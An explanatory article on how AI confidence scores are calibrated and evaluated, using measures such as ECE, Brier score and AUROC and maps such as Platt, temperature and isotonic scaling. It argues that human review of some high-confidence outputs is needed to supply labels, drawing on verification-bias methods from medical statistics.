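# Whether AI confidence scores need human correction, and how reviews of high-confidence outputs supply it

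## What a confidence score says, and how it is checked against accuracy

A confidence score is an AI model's estimate, from 0 to 1, of the probability that one of its outputs is correct. Organisations use these scores to decide which outputs need human review, acting directly on high-scoring ones and sending low-scoring ones to a reviewer. This makes sense only if the scores match how often the outputs are correct, and checking that requires a record of which ones were.

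The US government has run a system of this kind for over a decade. Every year the Bureau of Labor Statistics collects short accounts of workplace injuries from employers and assigns each one standard codes for the worker's occupation, the nature of the injury, the body part and so on. Before the 2014 survey, people did all the coding. Since then, according to the bureau's *Automated Coding of Injury and Illness Data*, software has assigned a code whenever its confidence exceeds a preset threshold. In the first year, the software assigned 26% of occupation codes and no codes of any other type. By 2021–22 it assigned about 92% of all codes.

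### Where the number comes from

The injury coder is a classifier, meaning a model that picks one label from a fixed list. Internally it computes a raw score $z_k$ for each label $k$, and a formula called the softmax turns the raw scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$\hat p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three candidate codes become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The model outputs the first code with a confidence score of 0.67.

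A language model writes its answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time rather than choosing from a fixed list, and each token has a probability given the text before it. Multiplying these probabilities would give long answers lower scores, so a common score is their geometric mean, one of several formulas set out in *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025). Tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 give 0.71. This score depends on the wording as much as the content. "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer, as Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, but they are different strings with different probabilities. The score also depends on the preceding text. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) held each answer fixed across five open models and four question sets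 and changed only the prompt around it, and the average token score went from 0.149 to 0.732.

Another approach is to ask the same question several times, with some randomness in the generation, and use the share of replies that agree with the most common one as the confidence score. If eight out of ten replies match, the score is 0.8. This takes ten runs instead of one, and a model that makes the same mistake every time still scores 1.0.

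A prompt can also ask the model for a number. This takes little extra computation and works on commercial models whose internals are inaccessible, but the number is itself generated text and changes with the wording of the request. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five small Qwen2.5 models about their answers in three formats: a number from 0 to 100, a verbal label from "certain" to "no idea", and a bet that the model could decline. The three barely correlated (between −0.07 and 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement in ranking). In 13,121 of 15,000 replies the stated number was 90 or higher, yet in 26.8% of those cases the same model declined the bet. A right answer earned one point and a wrong one lost two, so the bet was worth taking whenever the chance of being right exceeded two thirds,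 well below the 90% or more that the models had stated.

Developers can also train a separate scorer on examples of right and wrong answers. No scoring method guarantees that outputs with a score of 0.8 are right 80% of the time, so someone has to check how often they are.

### Comparing scores with outcomes

A model is calibrated if its scores pass that test at every level. In the example that Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, use, 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8 should include 80 correct ones. Formally, for every score $p$ that the model produces,

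$$\Pr(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p.$$

Calibration is a property of groups of outputs. A single output with a score of 0.8 is either right or wrong, and neither result contradicts the score.

Take an invented example. A system codes ten injury reports, and an expert then checks every one.

| Report | Confidence | Correct? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | yes | 0.0025 |
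| 2 | 0.95 | yes | 0.0025 |
| 3 | 0.95 | yes | 0.0025 |
| 4 | 0.95 | no | 0.9025 |
| 5 | 0.70 | yes | 0.09 |
| 6 | 0.70 | yes | 0.09 |
| 7 | 0.70 | no | 0.49 |
| 8 | 0.70 | no | 0.49 |
| 9 | 0.30 | yes | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.30 | no | 0.09 |

Six of the ten codes are correct, so accuracy is 0.60. The mean confidence is 0.72. Overconfidence is mean confidence minus accuracy, here 0.12. If the difference is negative, the model is underconfident.

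That one figure averages over a mixed picture. A reliability diagram shows the detail: it sorts outputs into confidence bins and plots the accuracy in each bin against the confidence. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Here the group at 0.95 has an accuracy of 0.75 and the group at 0.70 has an accuracy of 0.50, so both points fall below the diagonal. The pair at 0.30 also has an accuracy of 0.50, which puts its point above. (The diagram does not show how many outputs each point stands for, as Guo and colleagues warn, and the last point rests on two.)

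The expected calibration error, or ECE, boils the diagram down to a number. It is the average gap between accuracy and confidence, ignoring sign, with each bin weighted by its share of the outputs:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\bigr|$$

All three gaps in the table happen to be 0.20, so the ECE is 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.20. This is higher than the overconfidence of 0.12 because the underconfident pair no longer cancels part of the overconfidence in the other two bins. The ECE also depends on how the reports are binned. If all ten are put in one bin, the errors partly cancel again and the ECE drops to 0.12, although no score has changed. Lin and colleagues note that, on real data, such choices can change which of two methods looks better.

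The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, counting a correct output as 1 and a wrong one as 0. It needs no bins, and a lower score is better. The last column of the table adds up to 2.65, so the Brier score is 0.265. Report 4, the confident mistake, accounts for a third of the total.

This scoring method comes from weather forecasting. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau wanted a measure that forecasters could not improve by hedging. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) proposed one that rewards them for reporting the probability they believe. His worked example also used ten forecasts, all of rain, which scored 0.19 on his original scale. That scale runs from 0 to 2 and gives double the modern figure.

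### Calibration, accuracy and ranking

A model that gives every output a confidence score of 0.8 and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero. But its scores are useless for deciding which outputs to check, because good and bad outputs get the same score. Calibration also doesn't measure accuracy. A model that always gives 0.5 and is right half the time is just as well calibrated, while a model that always gives 0.7 and is right 99% of the time is badly calibrated but highly accurate.

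The constant score cannot rank correct outputs above wrong ones. The usual measure of ranking is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) explains it simply: if every correct output is paired with every wrong one, the AUROC is the share of pairs in which the correct output has the higher confidence, with ties counting as half. The table above has 6 × 4 = 24 such pairs. The correct output has the higher confidence in 11 and ties in 8, so the AUROC is 15/24, or 0.625. A constant score always gets 0.5, the same as guessing.

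The Brier score responds to both properties, and a decomposition from 1973 by Allan Murphy separates them:

$$\text{Brier} = \text{reliability error} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}$$

The reliability error is the calibration gap squared. Resolution measures how far each group's accuracy is from the overall accuracy, so it is larger when the scores sort outputs into groups that differ in accuracy. Uncertainty depends only on the overall accuracy. For the ten reports, the terms are 0.04 − 0.015 + 0.24 = 0.265. A constant score of 0.6 would have given 0 − 0 + 0.24 = 0.24, a lower and therefore better result. The ten scores carry some information about which codes are right, but their miscalibration adds more to the total than that information subtracts.

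The same thing happens on real data. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (Alves and Vermeersch, 2026) compared several scores for one small language model's answers, almost all to reading-comprehension questions. When the model stated its own confidence, the ECE was fairly good, at 0.07, but the AUROC was only 0.57. The scores clustered near the model's overall accuracy of about 80%, so they behaved much like the constant 0.8. A small scorer trained on the model's internal activations had a worse ECE, 0.22, but an AUROC of 0.88. Choosing by ECE alone would mean picking the wrong score. The trained scorer's poor calibration was also the easier defect to fix. A recalibration map, a function that converts raw scores into corrected ones, cut its ECE to 0.006 without changing the ranking, whereas no such map can help a score that does not rank correct answers above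 wrong ones.

Ghosh and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern with different models and questions. On 842 questions, stated confidence had about half the ECE (0.037 against 0.070) but also half the resolution of agreement among repeated answers.

*Beyond ECE* (2026) proves that a model can have a low ECE and still make a handful of confident errors, which is a worse problem than poor ranking. Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs. Ten have a confidence of 0.99 and are all wrong, and the other 990 are perfectly calibrated in their own bins. The ten errors add 0.01 × 0.99 to the ECE, or just under 0.01. All of the model's highest-confidence outputs are wrong, and people are least likely to check those, yet most people would call a model with that ECE very well calibrated.

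### The threshold workflow

The standard way to use confidence scores is to pick a threshold, accept every output above it without review ("auto-accept" it), and send the rest to a person. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) calls this kind of selective review the dominant way to combine human and machine work in data labelling with language models.

With a threshold of 0.53 on Alves and Vermeersch's trained scorer, 62% of answers went through automatically, and 95% of those were correct. The errors among them amounted to about 3% of all answers. Of the answers sent for human review, 43% were wrong, against 19% overall, so reviewers spent their time where mistakes were concentrated. The stated confidence scores had a low ECE but could not be used to automate any answers at that standard of accuracy.

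Choosing the threshold requires labelled cases. *Autocoding the Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses*, a slide deck by the economist Alexander Measure, describes the method used at the Bureau of Labor Statistics. A panel of experts recoded 1,000 injury reports to establish the true codes. The Bureau then tried every threshold from 0 to 100%, using the software's code above the threshold and the human code below it, to find the one that best matched the experts' codes. At this stage, the expert codes provide evidence about every level of confidence, including the highest.

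Once the system is running, the operator stops getting that evidence. With a threshold of 0.9, reports 1 to 4 of the ten go into the statistics without review, including the wrong one. A reviewer examines reports 5 to 10 and finds three right and three wrong. The operator's table is blank under "Correct?" for the first four reports, so the reliability diagram loses its top point and nobody can calculate the ECE or the Brier score for all ten. The operator's records would look the same if all four accepted codes were wrong.

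So the outputs with the highest confidence produce no evidence about whether that confidence was justified, unless an error comes to light some other way, such as through a complaint. *OLAF* (2025), a framework for using language models to label software-engineering data, warns that relying too heavily on model confidence can spread unverified errors.

The original test results offer some protection, but only while new cases resemble the old ones. When Alves and Vermeersch kept their scorer's threshold at 0.5 and applied the scorer to six question sets from outside its training, accuracy among the accepted answers fell from 95% to 88%. They could measure the fall because they had reference answers for every question, but a live system has none for the answers it accepts. Operators can sometimes see a change coming, though most changes can't be identified by a keyword. For the 2020 survey,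 Bureau of Labor Statistics staff coded by hand every case that mentioned "covid" or "corona".

The obvious remedy is to have people review some high-confidence outputs too. Alves and Vermeersch recommend this to detect changes in the incoming cases and to supply data for retraining, and Measure advises holding back a sample of cases and continually reassessing the system. Commercial tools already allow such reviews. Amazon A2I, an AWS service for managing human review, lets customers choose what goes to a reviewer by a confidence threshold or by a random sampling percentage, though only random sampling can select outputs above the threshold.

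## Why a confidence score has to be learned from labelled cases

Reviewing high-confidence outputs produces labelled cases, which are outputs with a record of whether each one was correct. Nobody can correct a confidence score without such cases, because both the formulas for evaluating a score and the methods for improving it require knowing whether the outputs were correct.

### Proper scoring rules

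Suppose an output has a true probability $q$ of being correct and the model gives it a confidence of $p$. The squared error is $(1-p)^2$ if the output is correct and $p^2$ if it is wrong. On average, that comes to

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The last term does not depend on $p$, and $(p-q)^2$ is smallest when $p = q$. So the best score to report is the true probability $q$, and any other score increases the expected penalty by the square of its distance from $q$.

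Of the four injury reports with a confidence of 0.95, three had the correct code. The mean squared error of the scores was 0.2275, which is 0.2² + 0.75 × 0.25. A score of 0.75 on all four would have reduced it to 0.1875.

Some sensible-looking rules lack this property. If the penalty were the absolute difference between score and outcome instead of the squared difference, a score of 0.75 on those four reports would have an average penalty of 0.375, while a score of 1 would have an average penalty of only 0.25. A forecaster judged by that rule would do best to give a score of 1 whenever the probability was above one half.

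Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the true distribution, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. The Brier score and the logarithmic score are both strictly proper. For an output given confidence $p$, the logarithmic score is a penalty of $-\ln p$ if the output is correct and $-\ln(1-p)$ if it is wrong. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), in the 1970s proper scoring rules found uses in economics and psychology as well as meteorology, and Savage made them a foundation for the theory of subjective probability.

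The true probability $q$ never appears in the data. An operator can instead compute the average squared error over actual outputs, but that requires knowing whether each output was right. If nobody checks the four reports at 0.95, the Brier score for all ten could be anything from 0.175 (all four right) to 0.535 (all four wrong). The model's own scores can't fill this gap. If the operator assumes that 95% of those codes are right, the formula gives 0.95 as the best score to report, and the same reasoning would confirm any model's scores, however wrong they were.

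Most classifiers already train on a proper scoring rule, the logarithmic score (also called cross-entropy), but they still come out overconfident. Guo and colleagues found a likely reason, which is that once a network classifies nearly all its training cases correctly, it can still improve its training score by raising its confidence. During a stretch of training in one of their networks, the error rate on new images fell from 29% to 27% while the logarithmic score on those images got worse. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, think the full explanation is more complicated for very large networks. Either way, the model has already fitted its training labels, so correcting the scores takes labelled cases that it has not trained on.

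### Recalibration maps

A recalibration map changes a model's confidence scores without changing the model. The developer collects a calibration set of fresh labelled cases, fits a function from score to correctness, and applies it to every later score. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) note in *CalArena* that the function works on any model, even one whose internals are inaccessible, because it needs only the model's predictions.

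**Platt scaling**, which John Platt published in 1999, uses two numbers. Applied to a confidence score $c$, it first computes the logit, $\ln\frac{c}{1-c}$, which is 0 for a score of 0.5, positive above that and negative below. It then multiplies the logit by a slope $a$, adds a constant $b$, and converts the result back to a probability:

$$\hat c = \sigma\bigl(a \cdot \text{logit}(c) + b\bigr), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

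The developer picks the $a$ and $b$ that give the best logarithmic score on the calibration set. A slope between 0 and 1 pulls scores towards the middle, and the constant moves them all up or down.

**Temperature scaling**, which Guo and colleagues proposed for neural networks in 2017, divides all the raw scores by one number, the temperature $T$, before the softmax. With $T = 2$, the raw scores 2, 1 and 0 from the earlier example become 1, 0.5 and 0, and the confidence in the first code drops from 0.67 to 0.51. The first code still scores highest, so the model's answers and accuracy stay the same. On a set of photographs in 100 categories, temperature scaling cut the ECE of a 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3%. Mattei and Loureiro trace the method to the statistician David Cox, who used it in 1958 to test whether yes-or-no forecasts were calibrated.

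For a single confidence score, temperature scaling is the same as Platt scaling with $a = 1/T$ and $b = 0$. Without the constant $b$, it can't bring a score above 0.5 to below 0.5, because dividing a positive logit by any temperature leaves it positive. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, tested eleven small models on two sets of questions and found that this limit affected eight of the 22 combinations. Gemma3-1B's stated confidence was high, but it answered only 25.5% of a set of school science questions correctly, for an ECE of 0.687. The best temperature reduced the ECE to 0.262, and Platt scaling reduced it to 0.030.

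Temperature scaling also goes wrong if the calibration set contains no errors, because pushing every confidence up to 1 then gives the best logarithmic score. Mattei and Loureiro point out that this usually happens because the calibration set is too small, and that the "correction" then makes overconfidence worse. This could easily happen to someone who checks a few dozen high-confidence outputs and finds nothing wrong. One of their remedies is to forbid temperatures that raise confidence.

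**Isotonic regression** uses no fixed formula and assumes only that accuracy never falls as the score rises. It sorts the calibration cases by score and computes the accuracy at each score level. Where a level has a lower accuracy than the one below it, the procedure merges the two and gives both their joint accuracy, repeating this until no such pair is left. If only one of the four injury reports at 0.70 had been right, and one of the two at 0.30, both levels would get a score of 2/6, or 0.33.

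Fitting all three maps to the ten reports gives:

| Original score | Accuracy | Platt | Temperature | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 (4 reports) | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| 0.70 (4 reports) | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| 0.30 (2 reports) | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.50 |

The Brier score drops from 0.265 to 0.228 with Platt or temperature scaling and to 0.225 with isotonic regression. These figures overstate the improvement, because the same ten reports were used for both fitting and testing. Isotonic regression fits best here but no longer distinguishes 0.70 from 0.30. In Shen's experiments, it merged an average of 20 distinct confidence levels into about five, and sometimes into one, which leaves an operator few places to set a threshold.

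The best map depends on the shape of the error and the number of labels. Isotonic regression can correct any distortion that preserves the order of the scores, but it overfits more easily, as *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) notes. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) compared maps on predictions of which telephone customers would cancel their contracts. Isotonic regression did best for four of the five models, while temperature scaling failed on scores concentrated in two clusters. Across nearly 2,000 combinations of model and dataset, Berta and colleagues found that smooth maps beat maps that sort scores into bins. They ranked the methods by improvement in proper scores because the ECE depends too much on how it is computed.

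None of these maps can move a wrong output below a correct one that started with the same or a lower score. (Platt scaling could reverse the whole order with a negative slope, but Shen's fitted slopes were all positive.) Report 4, the confident mistake, gets the same new score as the three correct reports beside it. *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (2020) applied temperature scaling to its classifiers before looking for confident errors, so that the errors it found would be systematic mistakes and not just a result of badly scaled scores.

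### Errors hidden within one score level

*Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how much a map can leave uncorrected. As in the earlier constant-score example, a model gives every answer 0.8 and is right 80% of the time, so its ECE is zero. But its wrong answers all confuse minutes with hours, and anyone who knew this could predict every error from the question.

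To say what a map can fix, they split the mean squared error into three parts. Let $Y$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $P$ the original score, and $\tau(P)$ the score after recalibration. Let $Z$ be everything the system could use to judge an answer, such as its text, its length and the model's internal activations. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(Y-\tau(P))^2\bigr] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\text{Var}(Y \mid Z)]}_{\text{outcome noise}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\text{Var}(m(Z) \mid P)]}_{\text{hidden by the score}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\tau(P)-q(P))^2\bigr]}_{\text{mapping error}}$$

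where $m(Z)$ is the probability that an answer is correct given all of $Z$, and $q(P)$ is the accuracy among answers with score $P$. Outcome noise would remain even with the best possible use of $Z$. The middle term measures how much answers with the same score differ in their chance of being right. Mapping error is the gap between the reported score and the accuracy at that level, and it is the only part that a recalibration map can change.

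Suppose the model had originally given every answer 0.9. Its mean squared error would be 0.8 × 0.1² + 0.2 × 0.9² = 0.17. The best possible map lowers every score to 0.8, which removes the mapping error of 0.1² = 0.01, one seventeenth of the total. The remaining 0.16 is all due to information missing from the score, because the type of question determines whether the answer is right and so there is no outcome noise.

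Dey and colleagues also found a group like this in real data. They had Qwen2.5-3B, a small open language model, answer problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions. One group of 510 answers had an average confidence of 0.92, but 1.2% of them were correct. The 510 answers averaged 1,024 tokens, the maximum the software allowed. The researchers read 20 of the long answers and found that all 20 had been cut off before reaching a final answer.

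Finding this group took 572 labelled problems to search for a pattern and another 572 to confirm it. Once the group was known, a simple rule that flags answers of exactly 1,024 tokens could catch almost the same group without labels. Recalibration would have been a poor substitute because it would also have lowered the scores of good answers with the same confidence.

### Labels from the wrong population

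Guo and colleagues assume that the calibration set and the later cases come from the same distribution. When they do not, the learned correction can be badly wrong. Shen found that the best temperature for correcting Qwen2.5-7B's scores was 0.97 on the school science questions and 8.94 on TruthfulQA, whose questions play on common misconceptions. A score of 0.95 should therefore stay at 0.95 on the first set but drop to 0.58 on the second. This difference is hard to detect from the scores alone, since the median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 for every model on both sets.

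Dey and colleagues fitted an isotonic map to Qwen2.5-3B's answers to GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and applied it to the model's scores on MATH. The map raised the mean squared error of those scores from 0.176 to 0.185. A map fitted on 250 labelled MATH problems lowered the error to 0.160.

Since labels from the new population may be expensive, the researchers also tried to do without them. They used labelled GSM8K answers to train a probe, a small model that predicts whether an answer is correct from the language model's internal activations and token probabilities. They then ran the probe on unlabelled MATH answers and fitted an isotonic map using its predictions in place of real labels. This reduced the error to 0.165, most of the way to the result with real labels. Across six changes of model and subject matter, the method cut the error by 4.9% to 16.4% compared with a map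 fitted on the old labels.

This is good evidence that unlabelled cases can help, but the method doesn't always work. With a different type of probe and twice as many GSM8K labels, the error for a Llama model on MATH was 0.249, slightly worse than the 0.247 of its unadjusted scores. An operator with no labels from the new population could not tell whether the method had helped.

Dey and colleagues prove that more unlabelled data would not settle how to correct the score. Suppose the original score and the probe's prediction are both 0.5 for every answer, in one population where 70% of the answers are correct and in another where 30% are. Without labels, the two populations can have the same answers, scores and predictions. A corrected score of $r$ adds an error of $(r-0.7)^2$ in the first population and $(r-0.3)^2$ in the second. The safest choice is 0.5, which adds 0.04 in both, because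 any other choice adds more than that in one of them. In general, if the probe can be off by $\sqrt{\delta}$ at a given score, every map has a worst-case extra error of at least $\delta$.

An accurate probe makes $\delta$ small, so the proof does not rule the method out. The extra error depends on the probe's average error at each score level. Errors that cancel within a level do little harm, but a constant offset does not cancel. In a simulation with three equally accurate probes and 2,000 unlabelled cases, the extra error was below 0.00004 for the two whose errors cancelled and 0.0064 for the one that always predicted 0.08 too high. To find out which kind of probe they have, operators need labelled cases from the population where they plan to use it.

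### Deciding whether to adopt a repair

An operator with a new map and some labelled cases still has to decide whether to use the map. Agreement with the probe can't show whether the map is good, because a probe always agrees perfectly with itself, even if it is biased. In one simulation by Dey and colleagues, comparing two scores against a biased probe led to the worse score being chosen.

Their own rule works like a series of bets on the new score, starting with a stake of 1. For each labelled question, the operator subtracts the old score's squared error from the new score's to get $D$, then multiplies the money by $1 - sD/B$, where $B$ is the largest value $D$ could have and $s$ is a fixed fraction between 0 and 1. The money grows when the new score does better. If the new score is no better on average, the expected amount never exceeds 1, so the chance of reaching 20 is at most 5%. Adopting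 the new score only at 20 or more therefore limits the chance of adopting a useless repair to 5%. With several candidates, the threshold is 20 times the number of candidates, so five candidates require 100. The full rule averages the results for five values of $s$, and the guarantee requires fixing the number of labelled questions in advance.

In simulations where the new score was truly better, the rule needed between 250 and 1,000 labelled questions, with eight answers to each, to adopt an improvement reliably. The researchers also replayed the rule 47,400 times on stored answers from real models. In 43% of these runs it adopted a repair that lowered the error, against 15% for a standard statistical test, and it never adopted one that raised the error on separate test questions. Over 99% of the adopted repairs were predictors that used more information than the original score, which fits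 the finding that a recalibrated score can leave most of the error in place.

A lower squared error does not guarantee better decisions about what to review. Suppose a review costs 0.10 and accepting a wrong answer costs 1. Accepting an answer with score $s$ has an expected cost of $1-s$, so the operator should accept any answer scoring at least 0.90. Dey and colleagues applied this policy to Qwen2.5-3B's answers to harder MATH problems, using two versions of their probe-based map. With the map fitted on easier problems, the highest score was 0.900015, and 73% of answers were accepted without review. With the map refitted on the harder problems, the highest score was 0.899516, so every answer went to review.

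The two maps had almost the same squared error. But isotonic regression had given nearly three quarters of the answers practically the same score, right at the threshold, so a change of 0.0005 moved all of them across it. Before adopting a new map, an operator should check how many outputs cross the threshold. This check doesn't require labels, but determining whether the change is an improvement does.

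### Where the labels come from

In this theory, correcting a score requires outcomes from the deployment population (the cases the system is used on). Accurate outcomes are equally useful whether a person or a machine recorded them, so people are needed only where nothing else supplies the outcomes.

Organisations can get some labels without reviewing their models' outputs. If a bank's model scores a fraudulent payment as legitimate, the customer may notice the charge and report it. A telephone company finds out which customers leave. But these labels can be late or missing. Customers overlook some fraudulent charges, and a bank that blocks a payment may never learn whether it was genuine.

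Software can check other outputs directly. A proof checker checks every step of a formal proof, and a unit test runs a piece of code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Such checks can label every output, including those with the highest confidence. These labels can still be wrong, because a program can pass all its tests and fail on an untested input, and a valid proof may establish a different statement from the one its user had in mind.

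Dey and colleagues also used software to produce the labels for their mathematics experiments, comparing each final answer with a reference answer. That works on a benchmark, but a live system has no reference answers. For a separate collection of 10,000 questions on mixed subjects, they used automated grades. They warn that such grades can reflect the grader's bias or mistakes, and that repeating the grading does not reveal all of them.

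By contrast, no test fails when a moderation model labels a hateful post harmless with a confidence of 0.98. Users may report the post, but if nobody does, that doesn't show the post was harmless. Whether it counts as hate speech depends on how people read it and apply a policy, so somebody has to judge it. No later event reveals the right injury code either, so the Bureau of Labor Statistics needed its panel of experts.

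Human labels can be wrong too, and a calibration map is fitted as if they were correct. Suppose a classifier marks 100 posts as not hateful, each with a confidence of 0.98, but ten of them are hateful and the reviewers recognise only five of those. The recorded accuracy is 0.95, so isotonic regression lowers the score to 0.95, when the correct figure is 0.90.

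## What a partial review can establish about unreviewed outputs

An operator who has people check only the low-confidence outputs gets no labels for the outputs with the highest confidence scores. Suppose a system produces 10,000 outputs and automatically accepts 8,000 of them, which have a mean confidence of 0.98. Reviewers check the other 2,000, which have a mean confidence of 0.70, and find that 68% are correct. The operator wants to know what fraction of all 10,000 are correct.

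The reviewers confirmed 1,360 of the 10,000 outputs as correct. Their labels are consistent with any overall accuracy from 13.6%, if every output accepted without review is wrong, to 93.6%, if all of them are right.

Statisticians call these limits identification bounds. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) credits the approach to a 1989 paper by Manski and shows that, without further assumptions, the gap between the bounds equals the share of missing outcomes, here 80%. Running another million outputs through the same workflow would not narrow the gap, because 80% of those would also go unchecked.

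Assumptions can narrow the range of possible overall accuracy. If the 8,000 accepted outputs are at least as accurate as the reviewed ones, overall accuracy is at least 68%. If their scores are right on average, 7,840 of them are correct and overall accuracy is 92%. The first assumption is plausible, but the second is what the operator needs to check.

### Verification bias

Medical researchers met this problem when evaluating diagnostic tests. Patients who test positive usually get a definitive examination, such as a biopsy, while most who test negative do not. A study that counts only the patients who were examined therefore misjudges the test. This error is called verification bias.

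Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies*, give a hypothetical example in which 500 people have a scan for cancer:

| Scan result | Patients | Biopsied | Cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 |

The biopsy results overstate the scan's sensitivity (the share of all cancers that it detects) because doctors biopsied three quarters of the patients with abnormal scans and only a tenth of the others. Among the biopsied patients, 50 of the 55 with cancer had an abnormal scan, or 91%, but this count leaves out most of the cancers that the scan missed.

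Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a correction method in 1983. It assumes that, among patients with the same test result, the unverified ones have the disease as often as the verified ones. Two thirds of the biopsied patients with abnormal scans had cancer, so about 67 of all 100 patients with abnormal scans would have it. One eighth of the biopsied patients with normal scans had cancer, so 50 of all 400 patients with normal scans would have it. The corrected sensitivity is 67 out of 117, or 57%. The specificity, which is the share of healthy patients with a normal scan, rises from 58% to 91%.

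For a confidence threshold, the "disease" is a wrong output and a "positive" result is a score low enough to trigger a review. Sensitivity is the share of all errors that the threshold sends to a reviewer. In the example of 10,000 outputs, reviewers found 640 errors, all in outputs that scored below the threshold. Calculated from the review records alone, the threshold's sensitivity is 100%, and it would still be 100% if half the accepted outputs were wrong.

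The correction requires a representative sample of verified negatives. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* (Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues, 2022) analyses a prostate cancer study in which 221 men tested negative on all three screening tests. Only one of them had a biopsy, and he had it because separate software had detected a lesion on his scan. The Begg and Greenes method would apply his result to the other 220. Day and colleagues recommend verifying a random share of the people who test negative.

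Another common way to fill the gap is to use a cheaper check for the negatives. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2011) describes a study of a physical test for elbow fractures. Patients who failed the test were supposed to get an X-ray, and those who passed got a phone call a week or so later. The study treated the two checks as equivalent. But 181 patients who had passed were X-rayed anyway, and when de Groot and colleagues used those X-rays to correct the results, the share of passing patients who had no fracture fell below the 97% that doctors wanted. An operator makes the same mistake by having experts check the low-confidence outputs and counting the accepted high-confidence ones as correct unless a customer complains.

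### When missing labels distort calibration

Verification bias affects some performance measures differently from others. In *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022) simulated 10,000 patients and a perfectly calibrated model that predicted each patient's risk of an outcome. They then hid some of the outcomes in five ways and measured the model's performance on the rest.

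| Outcomes recorded | Accuracy (true value 0.75) | AUROC (true value 0.84) | Calibration curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random half | 0.75 | 0.84 | Intact |
| Mostly hard cases | 0.63 | 0.68 | Intact, few labels at high confidence |
| Mostly easy cases | 0.85 | 0.91 | Intact, few labels near 0.5 |
| All negatives, half the positives | 0.75 | 0.84 | Model seems to overestimate risk |
| All positives, half the negatives | 0.75 | 0.84 | Model seems to underestimate risk |

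The second row resembles the threshold workflow, since people mostly review cases that are hard for the model. The model looks much less accurate than it is, but its calibration curve is correct because the recorded cases are typical of all cases with the same predicted risk. The remaining problem is that few high-confidence cases have labels, and under a strict threshold none do.

In the last two rows, the outcome affects whether anyone records it, and this does distort measured calibration. Take 100 outputs with a confidence of 0.90, of which 90 are correct. If all ten customers who got a wrong output report back but only 45 of the other 90 do, the recorded accuracy is 45 out of 55, or 82%. The model looks overconfident although its scores are right. Records based on complaints or voluntary feedback can have this error.

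If the probability of recording each outcome is known, weighting can remove the distortion. Each recorded case counts in inverse proportion to that probability, so a correct output with a 50% chance of being recorded counts twice. The 45 correct outputs then count as 90, and the accuracy is 90%. In Corbin and colleagues' simulations, this weighting restored every measure to its true value in all five scenarios. But the researchers had set the probabilities themselves, and an operator relying on customer feedback would have to guess them.

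Weighting the recorded cases cannot make up for cases that had no chance of being recorded. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, warn that standard corrections often fail on such data even when no hidden factor influenced the selection. They propose using the consistency of experts' decisions to fill some of the gaps.

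The curves in the second and third rows also stayed intact partly because the simulated model's predictions reflected everything about a patient that affected the outcome. Real confidence scores leave out some of this information, so the way reviewers choose outputs can bias the accuracy they measure. Suppose half the outputs with a score of 0.90 are short and 98% correct, while the other half are long and 82% correct. The score is calibrated, but reviewers who check only short outputs because they are quicker will measure an accuracy of 98%. De Groot and colleagues make the same point about medical tests. Estimates of the share of positive or negative results that are right are unbiased if the choice of whom to verify depends only on the test result, but biased if it also depends on other information about the patient.

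Corbin and colleagues then tested a remedy with hospital records from Stanford. They trained three models to predict whether a blood test would come back abnormal and simulated an alert advising doctors not to order tests with predictable results. If doctors follow the advice, the hospital never learns the results that the model was surest about. The AUROC on the remaining tests was up to 20% lower than the true figure. The researchers suggest this gap is large enough for a hospital to scrap a model that works.

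The remedy was to withhold a random 5% of the alerts. In those cases, doctors order tests as usual, and each result counts 20 times to stand in for the tests that nobody ran. The weighted AUROC matched the true one at every alert threshold. The method ignores results from doctors who saw an alert and ordered the test anyway, because their reasons may not be in the records. Withholding fewer alerts makes the estimate less precise, because each result then has to stand in for more missing ones.

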